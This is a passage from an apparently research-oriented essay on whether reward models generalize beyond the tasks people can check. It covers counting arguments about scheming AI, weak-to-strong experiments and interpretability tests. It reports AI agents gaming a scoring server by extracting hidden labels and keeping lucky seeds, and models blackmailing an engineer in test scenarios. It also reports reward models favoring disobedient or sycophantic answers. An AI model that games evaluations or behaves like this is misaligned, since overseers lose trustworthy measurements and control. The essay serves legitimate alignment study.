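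Networks that fit the same data equally well can still behave differently elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2020 under the name underspecification. They trained networks that differed only in their random seed and performed almost equally well on held-out data, but diverged on harder tests, such as retinal photographs from a kind of camera missing from the training set. The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues later trained diverged in much the same way when used to choose among new summaries. Within each study, the networks presumably shared a bias toward simplicity, since the training procedure was the same. That bias narrowed the range of networks that training could produce, but it did not determine how each one would handle unfamiliar inputs.

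### The dispute over counting arguments

When nobody knows exactly what a learner's bias favors, one approach is to count the possibilities. Joe Carlsmith made an influential argument of this kind in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI system might become a "schemer", which pretends to be aligned during training in order to gain power later. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well for strategic reasons. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relied more on a "hazy" version of the argument, which says only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

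In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope argued against both versions by constructing a parallel argument with a false conclusion. In one experiment, a neural network was trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 training problems right. Almost all of them give wrong answers to the other problems. According to the parallel argument, the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to add.

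Bad solutions exist, so the network could have failed. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks got nearly everything right on the training set but less than 53% right on a test where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5% on the same test. They concluded that counting relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no known reason to favor one. They reject that rule and put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less.

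Commenters replied that the example should count the programs or weight settings that produce each function, rather than the functions themselves. That count can predict success where counting functions predicts failure. Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits, and any bits that a rule doesn't need can take any value. A 40-bit rule leaves 60 bits free, so 2^60 programs implement it, about a million times as many as the 2^40 that implement a 60-bit rule. Counting programs this way gives the same answer as the simplicity prior, so the dispute is again about which hypothesis is simpler. Belrose and Pope had doubts about that question, because a short description indicates high probability only in a language where probable hypotheses have short descriptions.

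Carlsmith replied that neural networks' success at generalizing reveals one of training's biases but doesn't show whether training also disfavors schemers. He compared this to guessing what Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, it is reasonable to guess Chinese food. Learning that Bob prefers golf to the cinema, although the town has far more cinemas, shouldn't change that guess much.

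This reply is even stronger for reward models. The truth-tracking and approval-predicting models both generalize perfectly to new five-paper summaries, so networks' usual success at generalizing to data of the same kind favors neither. Belrose and Pope also mention that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. That counts against a scorer that switches rules at a thousand papers, but not against an approval-predicting model, which applies the same rule throughout.

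A May 2026 essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, revived the dispute with a paradox about circles. If you inscribe an equilateral triangle in a circle and pick a chord of the circle at random, the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you pick it. The chance is 1/3 if you choose two endpoints on the circle, 1/2 if you choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint inside the circle. The essay recommends studying the process that selects AI systems, because a count over possible goals likewise depends on how one divides them up. One commenter objected that almost any reasonable way of dividing up the goals would still leave friendly ones a tiny share.

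Neither side's argument bears directly on certification, which fails if even one rival fits the tests. But Belrose and Pope's criticism undermines the further claim that a reward model probably predicts approval merely because there are more ways to miss the intended standard than to meet it. An argument that approval-predicting models are likely has to rest on how training works, for example on the fact that people's approval generates the labels.

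Training examples on which two possible rules disagree normally settle which one a system learns, as a small experiment that came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay shows. Researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. The network's bias favored the wrong rule, but moving the coin in just a few percent of the training games fixed the problem. For long summaries, the designers can supply examples on which the rules disagree only for faults they plant themselves.

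### Concepts the model already has

A reward model is built on a pretrained language model, which has probably already formed some representation of faithfulness, meaning whether a claim follows from the evidence. The labels then only have to indicate that the score should measure faithfulness, and somewhat unreliable labels might be good enough for that.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem. Weak-to-strong generalization happens when a capable model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. In the paper's simplified setting, each input is a long list of numbers, and the right answer depends on how far the input lies along one true direction. The weak supervisor labels inputs using a slightly different direction, and the student has to find the true one.

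For the kind of hard concept that Yao and colleagues study, a student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from perfectly correct labels, when the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true one. With 10,000 dimensions, the correlation between them is typically about 0.01, and training cannot amplify a signal this weak with that many examples.

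Pretraining gives the student a better start. Yao and colleagues model it as finding the direction along which the unlabeled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the true one, the weak supervisor's labels pull the student closer still, and it can overtake the supervisor. The improvement then levels off. The bound on the student's final squared distance from the true direction approaches

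7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

up to terms that vanish as the number of dimensions grows. Here δ sets the size of the training steps, G limits the noise in each step, μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward the truth, and φ measures the supervisor's systematic bias. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but the second remains however small the steps are. If φ is 5% of μ, it contributes 0.005, which corresponds to an angle of about four degrees. Doubling the bias would quadruple the contribution.

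In simulations, students with a good start quickly overtook the supervisor, but very long training slowly moved them back toward its level as they learned its systematic errors. The compression argument raises the same worry, since enough flawed labels would favor learning the flaws too. Stopping early may therefore help.

Yao and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took snapshots at successive stages of pretraining from two small open language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B (2023) and 317 from OLMo-7B (2024). On each snapshot, they trained a scoring layer with labels from a supervisor model of about a billion parameters. Students built on the earliest snapshots, such as Pythia's first 15, did not surpass their supervisor. Those built on later snapshots did, and their accuracy eventually leveled off. How well a probe could read the relevant concept from a snapshot was a good predictor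 of the student's accuracy, accounting for about 90% of the variation for Pythia on harmlessness labels.

These results make it plausible that pretraining supplies concepts that imperfect labels can identify, but they don't show which concept the labels identify when two are available. The correct answers in the helpfulness dataset are human preferences, so a student that outperformed its supervisor there had become better at predicting what people prefer. The theorem doesn't settle the question either, because if the "true direction" stood for expert approval, it would describe a student that learns to predict approval very well.

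A language model surely forms a concept of human opinion in pretraining. Its training text includes book reviews, referee reports, exam feedback and arguments about what other people would think, and predicting such text requires a good model of human judgment. So the summary scorer probably starts with some representation of both faithfulness and what experts would say about it.

### What an appeal to bias has to establish

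The claim that neural networks prefer simple functions is too general to serve as the designers' bridge assumption, because it doesn't determine how their model will score a long summary. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and an explicit set of candidate hypotheses, and that any guarantee of success is relative to that set. On this account, the designers would have to choose the set and defend their choice.

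An appeal to bias would give real support if its defenders could show several things.

- The bias belongs to the training the designers actually used, including the pretrained model, the kind of labels and the length of training. A result about ideal learners, or about networks with the smallest possible weights, needs a further argument that ordinary training behaves similarly.
- It favors truth-tracking over approval-predicting in particular. Beating random functions or a scorer that switches rules at a thousand papers is much easier and doesn't address the serious rival.
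- The advantage is larger than the cost of the evaluators' systematic errors. With 10,000 labels and a shared blind spot affecting 1% of them, an advantage of 1,000 bits would leave 192, while an advantage of 500 would not survive.
- The model is able to apply the right rule to two thousand papers, as well as being inclined to.
- Any remaining disagreements with the intended standard are rare enough, or hard enough to find, that training a language model against the scores won't make them common.

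Nobody has shown all of this for a deployed reward model. The number of bits is especially hard to determine, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general and estimates from real networks depend on the compression method.

A more practical approach is to treat the bias as a testable hypothesis. If training favors truth-tracking, a model trained on labels from people with a known blind spot should often give the right score where those people would be mistaken. Researchers can test that prediction wherever they know the right answers and the people who supply the labels don't. Repeated success on varied tasks, with predictions stated in advance, would support the designers' assumption better than any general argument about simplicity. The designers would still have to assume that the same bias holds for summaries of two thousand papers.

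## Does accuracy on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

Researchers can't measure accuracy on outputs that nobody can judge, but they can simulate the problem using tasks with known answers. They hide those answers, train a model on worse supervision, and then score it against the hidden answers.

The experiment has two main forms. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small model labels the training data and makes many mistakes, much as people would if they couldn't fully follow the work. In an easy-to-hard experiment, the training labels are correct but cover only easy cases, and the hidden answers are for hard cases. The designers of the summary scorer face the easy-to-hard situation if experts fully check every five-paper summary, and a mixture of the two if they don't.

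Researchers usually report weak-to-strong results as **performance gap recovered** (PGR). They measure the accuracy of the weak supervisor, of a strong student trained on the supervisor's labels, and of a copy of the strong model trained on the correct labels, which they call the ceiling. Then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to measure all three accuracies.

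### Weak supervisors in 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used pretrained models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Their tasks included the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
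|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident answers, even against the weak label: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when student and supervisor were close in size | Passing labels up a chain of intermediate models |
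| ChatGPT reward modeling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the text of the responses, without the preferences: 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, even though they were trained only to copy them. The result was weakest for reward models. The team raised PGR there to 0.3–0.4 by combining the extra training on responses with early stopping, but they chose the stopping point by looking at the hidden labels, which they called cheating. Early stopping helped because students much larger than their supervisors tended to improve at first and then get worse as they learned the supervisors' errors, sometimes well before they had seen all the data once.

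Burns and colleagues also pointed out two ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem. The first is that people's errors may be much easier to copy than a small model's, at least for a model that has read a vast amount of human opinion. In the experiment, larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, so a small model's errors seem hard to copy. The experiment may therefore understate how readily a reward model learns to predict approval.

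The second is that the pretraining data included writing about these tasks, or similar ones, by people who could do them. No one has written reliable assessments of two-thousand-paper summaries. The team did find that students could surpass a weak supervisor without such data. When they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise vision models trained without classification labels, the students became far more accurate than AlexNet.

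In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved a theorem that explains part of the students' success. For models that predict numbers, with error measured as the mean squared difference, the student's true error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the "misfit", which is how far the student's predictions remain from the weak labels after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07.

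Designers can measure misfit without correct labels, so they could measure it for summaries of two thousand papers too. But the theorem holds only if fine-tuning can reach the correct function and the set of functions it can reach is convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Designers would have to assume both conditions. If the student can reproduce its evaluators' judgments exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

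### Harder tasks, and tasks chosen to expose the wrong rule

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), researchers trained an evaluator on easy problems, where they assumed human supervision was good, and then used it on hard ones. The evaluator could rank candidate solutions or serve as a reward model to train another model. This is close to what the summary scorer's designers want to do, except that the researchers had answers to their hard problems and could check how well it worked.

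Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) had already tested many kinds of transfer in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained reward models on one dataset in each pair and tested them on the other. In some pairs, the two datasets were very different. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Another, trained on easy visual pattern puzzles, scored 75% on much harder ones.

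These results suggest that the models had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions. Clymer and colleagues doubted this and wrote other pairs of responses for which that rule and a likely substitute would favor different responses. In one, the prompt told the model not to do something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it. The reward models often preferred the disobedient response. They also favored accurate answers when the prompt asked for inaccurate ones, and responses that repeated common human misconceptions.

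The reward models seemed to give higher scores to text that resembled what people write on the internet. A crude rule, choosing the response to which the pretrained model assigned higher probability, agreed with the trained reward model on 70% of test cases, while the reward model was right on only 66% of them on average. Larger models did better on the pairs that were merely different, but no better on average on the pairs designed to expose a wrong rule.

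The models are old and newer ones might do better, but the experiment's design is still useful. Tests on cases where two rules disagreed showed that transfer from programming to history was weaker evidence than it had seemed. A model that scores summaries could likewise transfer from medicine to economics, law and geology, and that would not show whether it follows the evidence or what experts would probably approve.

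Clymer and colleagues gathered the 15 hardest pairs into a benchmark and compared seven training methods, several of which used the model's internal activations. The best method was close to chance or worse on six of the 15. They noted that a language model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgment, so a method that succeeds on them might not work on tasks beyond human ability.

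### The automated study of 2026

In April 2026, nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, came close to a perfect score on a weak-to-strong problem that Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave them in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was to identify which of two chat responses people had preferred, which is what a reward model does.

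Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each started from a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared code and findings on a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

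The team then applied the agents' two leading methods to math and code, where the model had to say whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves.

| Task | Training data and familiar test data | Less familiar test data | PGR of the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | 0.97 |
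| Math | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 | 0.94 |
| Code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO | 0.47 |

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 0.47 was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The second method scored 0.75 on math but left the student worse than its supervisor on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgment before any training, and that judgment was much poorer for code.

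Next the team tried one method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, on a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The untrained strong model first compares each pair of responses under several phrasings of the question. A statistical model then estimates when the weak labels tend to be wrong, and Bayes' rule combines those labels with the strong model's comparisons to produce corrected labels for training. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's own preferences on this data were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers suspected they had elicited those preferences too crudely, since they had tried only a forced choice between A and B.

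Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report, it had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the 0.97 method would have worked in production.

### Hidden labels that weren't entirely hidden

The agents' training data contained no correct labels, but the labels still influenced which method won. The agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score calculated from the correct labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set."

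Repeated scoring can inflate a result. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 65% and the ceiling's is 75%, and an agent trains 100 versions of a student, each with a true accuracy of 70%. On a test of 500 questions, chance moves each measured accuracy by about 2 points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 75%, so a true PGR of 0.5 will look like 1.0.

Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On math, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The team had not foreseen any of these tricks, and it disqualified the hacked entries it detected. Limiting submissions stopped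 these tricks only when agents were allowed around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

Luck can't explain all of the 0.97, since the same method then scored 0.94 on math. But 0.97 is not an estimate of what designers could achieve on summaries of two thousand papers. Nobody could calculate a PGR for those summaries, so the designers would have to use a method that had scored best on another task. When methods have been transferred this way, the results have ranged from a PGR of 0.94 to worse performance, with no measurable gain in the one production trial.

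In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Those benchmarks also provide a score, but only for failures that someone knows how to test for.

### Changes in the data

Even on tasks humans can judge, success on familiar data is a poor guide to success on other data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained weak supervisors and strong students on one dataset, then tested them on the others in the same group. The students had about 8 billion parameters.

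On familiar data, students trained in the plain way came within 1.0 percentage point of the ceiling on average. On unfamiliar datasets, they fell 6.4 points short. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points. The other 5.2 remained when the strong model learned from the original dataset's correct labels, so better labels would not have removed most of the loss. This gives designers less reason to hope that perfectly checked five-paper summaries will be enough, although the datasets differed in so many ways that the cause is unclear.

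Le and colleagues reduced the shortfall to 5.5 points by penalizing the student when its internal representations drifted far from those of the pretrained model. Even with the penalty, one student beat its supervisor on familiar data but scored 2.6 points below it on another helpfulness dataset.

PGR can mislead in such comparisons. With one method in the study, the student beat its supervisor by only about one point, but its PGR was above 15 because the supervisor and ceiling were less than a tenth of a point apart. The same student did slightly worse than its supervisor on another dataset.

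*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) identifies one way transfer can fail. For example, a classifier that has to tell cows from camels can use the background as a shortcut, because most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. Only a minority show a cow in a desert or a camel in a pasture. The supervisor learns from one set of photographs and then labels another set for the student.

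Liu and colleagues proved, for a simplified regression problem, that the student always surpasses the supervisor given enough labels if the minority's share is the same in both sets. If the shares differ, the student may not surpass the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. They found the same pattern in experiments on standard image benchmarks, but did not study reward models.

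Still, reward models would often face this kind of change, because training a language model against the scorer can make polished but unfaithful summaries more common than they were in the scorer's training data.

Average accuracy can also hide where the errors are. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases in which the strong model was confidently wrong and the weak one was unsure. Across eight combinations of dataset and training procedure, these cases made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the strong model's errors. They call such cases "blind-spot deception", though the measurement doesn't show any intent to deceive. The experiments used the probabilities that language models assigned to responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models. Still, the summary scorer's designers have to worry about the same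 kind of error, a confident one that the supervisor can't judge.

### How alignment training generalizes in language models

Other work from 2026 studies language models that produce text or take actions. Reward models produce scores instead and may generalize differently. But both kinds of model usually start as pretrained language models and learn from a limited set of examples, so the findings are somewhat relevant to reward models.

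*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that adds a description of the evaluator to each training example, to indicate how good the feedback was. When the model is in use, its prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training, in the hope that the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

In one experiment, a language model was trained on political articles, each labeled with which of four known slants it had. When asked for "unbiased" writing, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop. The judge was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles.

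In the other experiment, a model earned rewards for agreeing with users' wrong answers to one-digit additions, and each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the prompt then described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without such statements. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the method worked in six of them and failed in three.

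The summary scorer's designers could do the same, labeling each expert verdict with the hours the expert spent on it and then asking for the verdict of someone with unlimited time. Harris and colleagues could see which runs had failed because they knew the correct sums. With a two-thousand-paper summary, the designers would see only that the six good runs and the three bad ones gave different scores. A run could also have learned to predict an evaluator who is more careful but still fallible, a problem that came up in the contest for ELK proposals.

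Anthropic's researchers have found both good and bad transfer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer. Training on cases close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct on the test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from acting in such a scenario. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

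Training data that look less like the test can sometimes transfer better. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training before fine-tuning also matters. They added a stage that used synthetic documents about a model's intended principles. Two models could then go through identical alignment fine-tuning and end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on, so the fine-tuning examples alone did not determine those values. Similarly, two scorers trained on the same 10,000 summaries could score long ones differently because of what their base models had learned earlier.

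### From twenty tested domains to one that nobody can test

But suppose the results had been much better. The summary scorer's designers train it on medicine and test it on 20 other domains with hidden answers. They define failure beforehand as accuracy more than five points below that of a model trained on the new domain's own correct labels. The scorer passes in all 20 domains.

If the scorer fails on a share p of all domains, and the 20 are independent random draws from those domains, the chance of no failures is

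(1 − p)^20

This is about 5% when p is 14%. The designers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the scorer fails on fewer than about 14% of domains. To lower the limit to 1%, they would need about 300 domains without a failure.

The domains are unlikely to be independent. Three mathematics datasets have a lot in common, and all 20 results come from the same base model. If the 20 domains fall into five groups that succeed or fail together, the designers have only five independent draws, and the limit rises to about 45%.

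The more serious problem is that the designers didn't choose the domains at random. They could only include domains for which someone had answers, which ruled out summaries of two thousand papers. Suppose the scorer fails on 2% of checkable domains and 60% of uncheckable ones. It then has a 67% chance of passing all 20 tests. If it passes, the designers would report a failure rate below 14%, when the rate they care about is 60%. Testing more checkable domains would only improve their estimate of the 2% rate.

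Testing only on checkable tasks excludes the domains where experts can't find the faults in outputs, and those are the domains where approval can differ from correctness. Selection does less harm when the excluded cases resemble the included ones. For example, a telephone survey leaves out people without telephones, but that hardly matters if they hold much the same opinions as everyone else.

### Better tests of the same assumption

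The designers could look for a trend instead of counting domains. They might measure accuracy on summaries of five, fifteen and sixty papers and, if it hardly changes, expect it to hold for summaries of somewhat more papers. Steady accuracy is reasonable evidence that the scorer doesn't get confused by longer texts, but only weak evidence that it isn't predicting approval. A scorer that predicts approval would stay equally accurate as long as experts could check everything, and its accuracy would start to fall once they couldn't, when the designers could no longer measure it.

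The designers could also deliberately limit what the evaluators can judge. Hurried readers would spend one afternoon labeling each summary of sixty papers, while a review team would spend months establishing the correct verdicts, which the designers would hide until the end. Where the readers missed a contradiction that the review team found, a reward model that predicts the readers' approval would give the wrong score, and one that tracks the truth would give the right score. The results would therefore be evidence for one hypothesis over the other. The test needs the kind of mistakes people make on long documents, and a small language model's mistakes may not resemble them. Burns and colleagues suggested a similar test in which children of about eight or nine would supervise a strong model.

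Passing would show that the scorer didn't just copy the hurried readers. But it might still predict what the review team would say, and the team would miss things in a summary of two thousand papers.

Another reply is that developers should validate the training method rather than the finished model. For each test domain, they train a new reward model by the same procedure, using labels as flawed or limited as those they will have for the real task, and compare its scores with the hidden answers. Then they run the procedure once on the real task. This tests a claim about how training behaves, which is also what the designers' bridge assumption is about.

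Using the correct answers only to choose between a few procedures has an advantage over training one model on the answers from all the domains. A model trained that way could learn to predict the people who supplied the answers, including any mistakes they share. Choosing between a few procedures carries too little information into the final model to teach it much about those people. The advantage disappears when the search is as intense as the automated one, with hundreds of hours of work and unlimited scoring. To keep the advantage, developers would need to settle on a short list of procedures early and leave whole domains untouched until the last step, roughly as Wen and colleagues recommend.

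Validating the method still restricts the test to domains that have answers. A method can also depend on something that varies between domains. The agents' second method worked on chat and math but did harm on code, where the student's own judgment was poor. The researchers could detect this because they had the answers for code. If the student's judgment is also poor on very long summaries, the method could do the same harm there, and no score would reveal it.

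Such a test gives the designers more support the more closely it resembles their own case. Twenty passes on short question-and-answer tasks would be weak evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if a procedure fixed in advance, using hurried readers' labels, repeatedly recovered most of the gap on sixty-paper summaries in several fields. None of the weak-to-strong experiments described above used people as the weak supervisors.

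## What internal evidence could show what a reward model tracks?

Besides comparing a reward model's scores with known answers, developers can inspect its weights, record its activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text), and change some of those activations to see how the score changes. This internal evidence can make it more or less likely that the model tracks truth rather than predicts approval, even where test scores can't, provided the two hypotheses predict different internal findings.

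Many findings don't meet that condition. Suppose researchers train a probe on the summary scorer's activations and it reliably detects unfaithful summaries. The scorer's base language model probably represented both faithfulness and expert opinion before anyone trained it to give scores, so the probe would likely work whichever one the score follows. If the probe had a 95% chance of working on a truth-tracking model and a 90% chance on an approval-predicting one, its success would multiply the odds that the scorer tracks truth rather than predicts approval by only 1.06. The designers need to know whether the score depends on the information the probe detects.

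### A test for the summary scorer

The designers could build on the test with hurried readers and summaries of sixty papers. They would separately vary whether a summary contains an error and whether a hurried reader would notice an error in that place. Some summaries would omit a contradiction that two abstracts state plainly, and others would omit one that appears only in an appendix table. The designers would then check which omissions real readers catch.

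Suppose a summary scores 2.0 if the model finds nothing wrong and 0.5 if it marks the summary down.

| | Prominent place | Obscure place |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Both models give 2.0 | Both models give 2.0 |
| Error | Both models give 0.5 | Truth-tracking gives 0.5, approval-predicting gives 2.0 |

The scores in the bottom right cell are already behavioral evidence about sixty-paper summaries. The internal part of the test looks for what produces them:

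1. The designers write matched versions of each summary. One pair differs only in whether a contradiction is missing, and another only in how easily a reader would notice that it is.
2. They train one probe to detect an error and a second to detect whether a reader would notice it. Each probe supplies a direction in the space of activations. The error probe has to work equally well on prominent and obscure errors, because otherwise it may be detecting what readers notice.
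3. They run the scorer on a summary with an obscure error and change its activations along one of the two directions, leaving the text as it is.
4. They repeat the change along random directions of the same size, and check that changing one property doesn't alter the other probe's reading.

For step 3, let e be the error direction, scaled to length 1, let h be the activations for the flawed summary, and let h_twin be those for its correct twin. The designers replace h with

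h + (e·h_twin − e·h) e

This sets the error reading to its value in the correct twin and changes nothing at right angles to e. A truth-tracking model's score should rise from 0.5 to 2.0, while an approval-predicting model's score should stay at 2.0 because readers would have missed the error anyway. If the designers instead make the activations indicate that a reader would notice the error, the approval-predicting model's score should fall to 0.5 and the truth-tracking model's score should not change.

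A real model might respond to both changes, which would suggest that its score mixes the two standards. It might also respond to neither, because the score doesn't use what the probes found or because the model stores the same information elsewhere.

The intervention has an advantage over the behavioral comparison because the designers can repeat it on a summary of two thousand papers without knowing the right score. They only need to see whether the score moves, though they must assume the direction still means the same thing at that length.

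Like the behavioral test with hurried readers, however, this one can't rule out a model that predicts the review team's verdicts.

### Following a score back through the network

Most interpretability tools were designed to trace how a text-generating model arrives at its next word, but a reward model outputs a single number. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) adapted the tools to reward models and tried them on two open ones, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with about 8 billion parameters.

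A reward model of this type usually computes its score at the last token of the text. There the network keeps a running total, a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and then of an MLP block, which processes the information at that token. If h is the final total, the score is

r = w·h + b

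where w is a fixed list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The list w is the reward direction. Only the part of h that lies along w affects the score.

The simplest tool is **projection**, which applies w to the running total after each layer to show where the preferred response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Nadaf did this for about 695 pairs of responses per model. In Skywork, the gap typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 64% to 78%, with much more variation between pairs. Earlier layers may already encode which response is better in a form that w doesn't detect, so a late gap doesn't show that this information appears late.

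**Attribution** divides the score among the components. Because h is a sum, so is the score:

r = b + w·(embedding) + sum over layers of [w·(attention output) + w·(MLP output)]

The embedding is the network's initial representation of the token. In both models, the very last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness alike. (ArmoRM scores 19 qualities and weights them differently for each prompt, so it has no single w. Nadaf used the average of its 19 directions.)

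Attribution calculates exactly what each component added to the score in one run, but it is only correlational evidence about causes, because it doesn't show what would have happened if a component had behaved differently. Suppose an early block detects an omitted contradiction and encodes it in a form that w ignores, and a late block uses that encoding to lower the score by 1.5. Attribution assigns the whole drop to the late block and none to the early one, although the score would not have dropped without the early block. Suppose also that a backup block would have lowered the score by 1.5 if the late block had failed. Then the score would have dropped just as much without the late block, which its large attribution does not show.

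Researchers can test these possibilities with **activation patching**. They run the model on the preferred response, replace one component's output with its output on the rejected response, let the rest of the network recompute, and measure the change in the score. Because they made the replacement themselves, they know it caused that change. The reverse swap puts a component's output on the preferred response into a run on the rejected one, to test whether that component alone can raise the score. In the example, suppose the preferred summary reports the contradiction and the rejected one omits it. The reverse swap would raise the score by 1.5 at the early block but change nothing at the late block, because the backup block would lower the score in the late block's place.

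Nadaf ranked all 64 attention and MLP blocks by attribution and again by patching effect, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean they were identical.

| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | 0.08 |

The attribution and patching rankings agreed slightly on two ArmoRM pairs and disagreed on the rest, and the only correlations significant at the 5% level were negative. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, attribution ranked the last three MLP blocks highest, while patching had the largest effects in the first two MLP blocks and the first attention block. Each figure in the table comes from a single pair of responses, because patching all 64 blocks took about half an hour per pair. The results show that attribution can mislead, but the sample is too small to estimate how often.

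The patching results also warrant some caution. Swapping the first MLP block changed Skywork's score by 30.3 points, while the average gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair was 6.4. The swap copies activations position by position, so in an early layer it mixes one response's words into another's. The large effect may therefore come partly from a scrambled input. Nadaf's library includes a check that flags patched activations unlike any the model normally produces. The designers of the summary scorer could reduce the problem by using twins that differ in one sentence and by changing only one direction.

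Even an intervention can be hard to interpret. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts by contrasting responses, added each to Skywork's activations, and found that all six raised the score. The confidence and hedging directions had similar effects, even though the two concepts should be close to opposites. Perhaps all six directions contained something more general, such as fluent writing. The effects were also almost proportional to each direction's overlap with w, so the intervention added little to what the projection had already shown.

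### Breaking activations into features

A direction found by contrasting two groups of texts can mix several properties. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of "features", of which only a few may be active at once:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

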